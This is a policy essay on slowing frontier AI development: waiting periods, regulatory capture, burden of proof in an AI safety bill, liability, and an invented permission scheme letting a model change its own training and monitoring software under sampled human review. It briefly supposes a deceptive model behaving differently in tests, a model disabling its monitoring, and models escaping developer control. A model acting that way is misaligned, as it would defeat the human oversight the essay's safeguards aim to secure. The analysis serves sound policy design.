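How much a wait slows a company depends on how much better the new model is at research, because the old model keeps working in the meantime. Suppose the next model needs *W* days of research with the old model's help, and that the new model would make research *s* times as fast. With no wait, the work takes *W* ÷ *s* days. With a wait of *w* days, the old model works for *w* days and the new one finishes the rest, so the total is *w* + (*W* − *w*) ÷ *s*. The wait therefore adds:

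*w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)

| New model makes research faster by a factor of | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 3 days | 18 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 | 13 days | 81 days |

A waiting period therefore means giving up little while models improve gradually, and much more if they start to improve in large jumps, which is when its supporters want it to work. But it never delays a model by more than *w* days.

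Two critics think that is far too little. The mathematician Häggström (2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*) assumes that a takeoff would run through six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and six of 90 days would add about a year and a half. Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

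In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would be a blunder if it meant resuming later from a worse position. He expects governments to try some form of pacing soon and worries that, without worked-out methods, they will choose a flawed one. His disagreement with Lifland depends on how close anyone is to making very capable AI safe. Waits of 90 days could cover much of the remaining time if a solution is a year or two away, but not if it is ten years away.

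### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, thinks the companies are serving themselves. In September, he suggested that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had set off the new push for regulation, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). After Amodei's second essay, Sacks accused him of regulatory capture, meaning that a company shapes the rules to keep out its rivals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's argument that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but makers of small custom models cannot.

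Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, which supports Sacks in principle. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $40 billion in revenue spends about 0.1% of it, while one with $100 million spends half. But Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would exempt the second company. According to Quartz (2026), it covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. If the November principles keep those thresholds, they would not cover Sacks's small custom models. Lawfare reports that startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the cost.

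Exempting companies from the rules for the sake of competition creates a different problem, because nobody has to test their models. Safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and alter. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, so a threshold based on capability may make more sense (Anthropic, 2026).

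*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks also asked in September why companies need Washington's permission to slow down. They don't, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed something since. But a company loses ground if it slows alone and gains ground if only its rivals slow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that no lab can risk slowing alone. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopted 14 for his own company. The difference gives a fair idea of how much he thought Anthropic could risk slowing down without a law.

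In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A company in the lead does benefit if everyone slows down equally, which is a good reason to have someone else set the limits but not a reason to have no limits.

### Who has to prove what

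The American rule on freight crews puts the burden of proof on the railway, which must show that one-person trains would be as safe as two-person ones. Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden on the opposite side.

Under the draft bill, the government could block a model's release or use only by showing that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

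The Commerce Department would make that case to a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

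It is very hard to prove that harm is imminent before it happens. Suppose officials believe a model has a 5% chance of helping someone cause $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $5 billion, five times the bill's threshold. But a judge who accepted that estimate would also be accepting a 95% chance that no such attack would happen, and might reasonably refuse to call one imminent.

The bill was also lax about who would test the models. Evaluators would need no licence. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits".

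Anthropic had a reason to want court review of government orders. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the summer of 2026 without any public explanation, and Anthropic cut off all users. Court review protects companies from arbitrary orders, but the bill went much further by requiring the government to win in court before it could act at all. An agency could instead order a short hold that lapses unless a court extends it. The company would get its hearing within weeks, and the public would not bear the risk in the meantime.

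Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained the proposals it had been advocating since June, and called them sensible. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. Hashim also says the draft's provisions on company security are better than those in the FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill in the House.

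Amodei's November principles would shift most of the burden of proof back to developers. A developer whose model crossed a capability threshold would need matching safeguards, and the agency would not have to show that a disaster was near. Developers could then face the same problem as railways under the crew rule, since a company cannot build a safety record for a model it may not use. Rio Tinto avoided that problem with its driverless trains because the Australian regulator approved one limited stage at a time.

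### What delay and refusal can buy

Friction can make AI safer in several ways, the simplest of which is giving testers time to gather evidence. Suppose they run 5,000 monitored sessions a day with a new model and see no serious incident. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule that applied to one-person trains, a 14-day wait would show, at 95% confidence, that such incidents happen less than once in 23,000 sessions, and a 90-day wait would show less than once in 150,000. If people then run 10 million sessions a day, the 14-day record is still consistent with as many as about 430 serious incidents a day, and the 90-day record with as many as 67.

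The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use, and a deceptive model might not. Much of the testing can run in parallel, so a company with enough computers could collect 90 days of evidence in 14 days. The work that needs calendar time is done by people, who read the results, find causes and make repairs, like the 18,000 security fixes at Anthropic.

Governments can already block or delay some uses of AI under laws written for other purposes. Export controls kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks, and Fortune reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a unit of the Commerce Department early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

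These powers work quickly, but they are unpredictable. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who work at think tanks that favour light regulation, warned that unexplained controls would make companies "slow-walk new models" (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). They are right about the effect, and they object mainly to the lack of explanation. The railways' inspection waiver also lets the regulator intervene at any time, but its conditions are public and numerical, so a railway knows most of the ways it could lose the waiver.

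Insurers and courts can put a price on risk without anyone's permission. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and Amodei wants to keep that incentive by letting people sue companies even when they follow the rules. But liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because they can't lose more than they are worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, so it has a reason to spend only a tenth of what prevention is worth. The cap on American passenger rail damages has the same effect on a smaller scale. For catastrophic risks, liability can therefore supplement preventive rules but not replace them.

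### A permission that can reverse itself

A regulator who can attach conditions has an option between refusal and full approval. The railways' inspection waiver, for example, includes numerical limits and an automatic return to the old schedule. The AI permission below and all its figures are invented.

An AI company wants its newest model to change the company's own training and monitoring software. By default, a person has to read every change before it goes live. The permission relaxes that rule on these terms:

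- A person reads one change in ten, chosen at random, and every change that an automatic monitor flags.
- The limit is two serious faults per 1,000 randomly chosen changes, counting only faults that the monitor missed. Outside evaluators check the count for each department every week.
- If a department exceeds the limit, people read all its changes from the following Monday. The relaxed schedule returns after four weeks under the limit.
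- If the model ever disables its own monitoring, the permission ends at once for the whole company, which has to apply again.
- The company publishes its totals every month, and the permission expires after a year.

The random sample corrects a weakness of the railway waiver, whose limits cover only track geometry, by having people keep looking for faults the machine misses. These readers will miss some faults too, so the evaluators should plant known faults among the changes and count how many the readers find.

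The sample size determines whether the limit works. In a department that makes 50,000 changes a week, people read 5,000 at random, and the limit is ten faults in that sample. If the true fault rate is half the limit, the department will exceed it by chance in about 1.4% of weeks. If the true rate is twice the limit, there is a 99% chance that the old schedule returns after the first week.

A department that makes 5,000 changes a week has only 500 in the sample, and the limit is one fault. The same good model would exceed the limit in 9% of weeks, and the same bad one would exceed it in only 59%. Small departments therefore need people to read a larger share of their changes. Pooling departments would solve the sample-size problem, but one bad department could go unnoticed among good ones.

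No such limit can measure the risk of a single catastrophe, so disabling the monitoring ends the permission outright. The design also works only where someone can restore the old arrangement, as the company can by putting its readers back. It would not work for a model that a million people have downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Friction where the danger is not

The most serious objection to relying on friction for safety is that most of it applies to the wrong people. Doctors, lawyers and subway operators face rules, licences and contracts, but the dangers Anthropic listed in June were biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. Criminals don't seek regulatory approval before using a model to break into a water company, and no professional licence is needed to have a model help train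 its successor.

The 2026 proposals address internal deployment by putting evaluators, waiting periods and blocking powers inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If those employees are right, a rule that covers only released models would not apply to the strongest ones.

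Misuse of openly released models is harder to address. A government can require tests before a company publishes a model, but it has little control after that, and none over a model that a foreign company publishes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues that controls on what developers build and who can use it become less practical as more companies learn to make powerful models, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. Alongside such controls, the paper recommends reducing the harm a capability can do once it is widely available, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, prefer this kind of resilience to confining powerful models to a few companies.

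Delay can give people time to adapt, although the two are often treated as alternatives. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If defenders get such a model months before attackers can download a similar one, they can fix the vulnerabilities first, but the delay helps only if they make those fixes.

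### Delay to protective technology

The same friction slows the defenders. Approvals and coordination delayed positive train control for years, even though it was a safety device. An electricity company that must recertify its control software after every change may leave a known vulnerability unpatched because fixing it means months of paperwork. Amodei writes that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He has also seen the harm that delay in medicine can do, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

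One reply is to apply the friction narrowly. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so the new model can start work on security or medicine on the first day. A power to block a release is much blunter, because it keeps the model from both defenders and attackers. Regulators could also approve security repairs faster than new features, but they would have to check for abuse, since a company could describe almost any update as a security repair.

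This objection is strongest against a long, general pause. If AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, as Amodei believes, each year of delay would lead to millions of preventable deaths. Lifland would reply that one catastrophe could kill far more people. Neither side has a reliable estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe, and Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful building will make the risks very small.

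### Rules that protect jobs

Many frictions exist because they protect jobs. New York's subway conductors kept their jobs on the L line through a contract, and the rail regulator's 2024 proposal on automated inspection would have protected jobs however good the machines were. If AI rules follow that pattern, they will be strictest where workers are best organised, which has little to do with where the models are dangerous.

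Whether evidence can change a rule matters more than the motive behind it. A rule that a person must check an AI's work is a safety rule if it relaxes when the error rate falls. Otherwise, it is a job guarantee. Job guarantees can be worth having, but legislators should argue for them openly, because false safety claims make people doubt the real ones. Still, workers are often the only people with both a strong reason to watch a machine and the knowledge to do it, as track workers were in the dispute over inspection. The employees who signed the July letter are in a roughly similar position at AI companies.

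### Rules that give way

Friction that depends on one official or one court can disappear quickly. The American rail regulator reversed itself twice on crew size, and a court overrode its refusals on track inspection. The export controls on Anthropic's models were imposed and lifted within weeks, and the companies can abandon their voluntary commitments at any time.

New federal laws are not imminent either. VandeHei and Allen note that none passed in the eleven weeks between Amodei's first essay and his second. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Parekh reports that their senators are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation.

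Several layers of rules are harder to remove than one. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, so that if Washington weakened its rules, California's would still stand. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI while giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, objected that a federal law that overrides state laws should at least be able to adapt. A rule that only Congress can change is durable, but it may be out of date within a year.

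### Less safe substitutes and other countries

A costly safety rule can push people towards a more dangerous alternative, as the American rail regulator once feared positive train control would. AI users can switch more easily than rail passengers, often by changing one line of code.

Whether a rule still helps depends on how many people switch and how much worse the alternative is. Suppose a rule halves the harm that a model does per use, from 1 to 0.5, and that the alternative does 3. If a share *d* of users switches, the average harm is:

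0.5 × (1 − *d*) + 3 × *d* = 0.5 + 2.5*d*

That is less than 1 only if *d* is below 20%. If a fifth of users leave, the rule has no net benefit, and if more leave, it does harm. A strict rule on a product with close substitutes can therefore be worse than a mild one. This is another reason to act inside the companies, where a 14-day wait gives customers no reason to leave.

A waiting period can still help companies in other countries catch up. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Lifland thinks a slowdown needs to last many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would require an agreement with China. The two countries have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If an agreement to slow down is impossible and China races ahead,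 Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.
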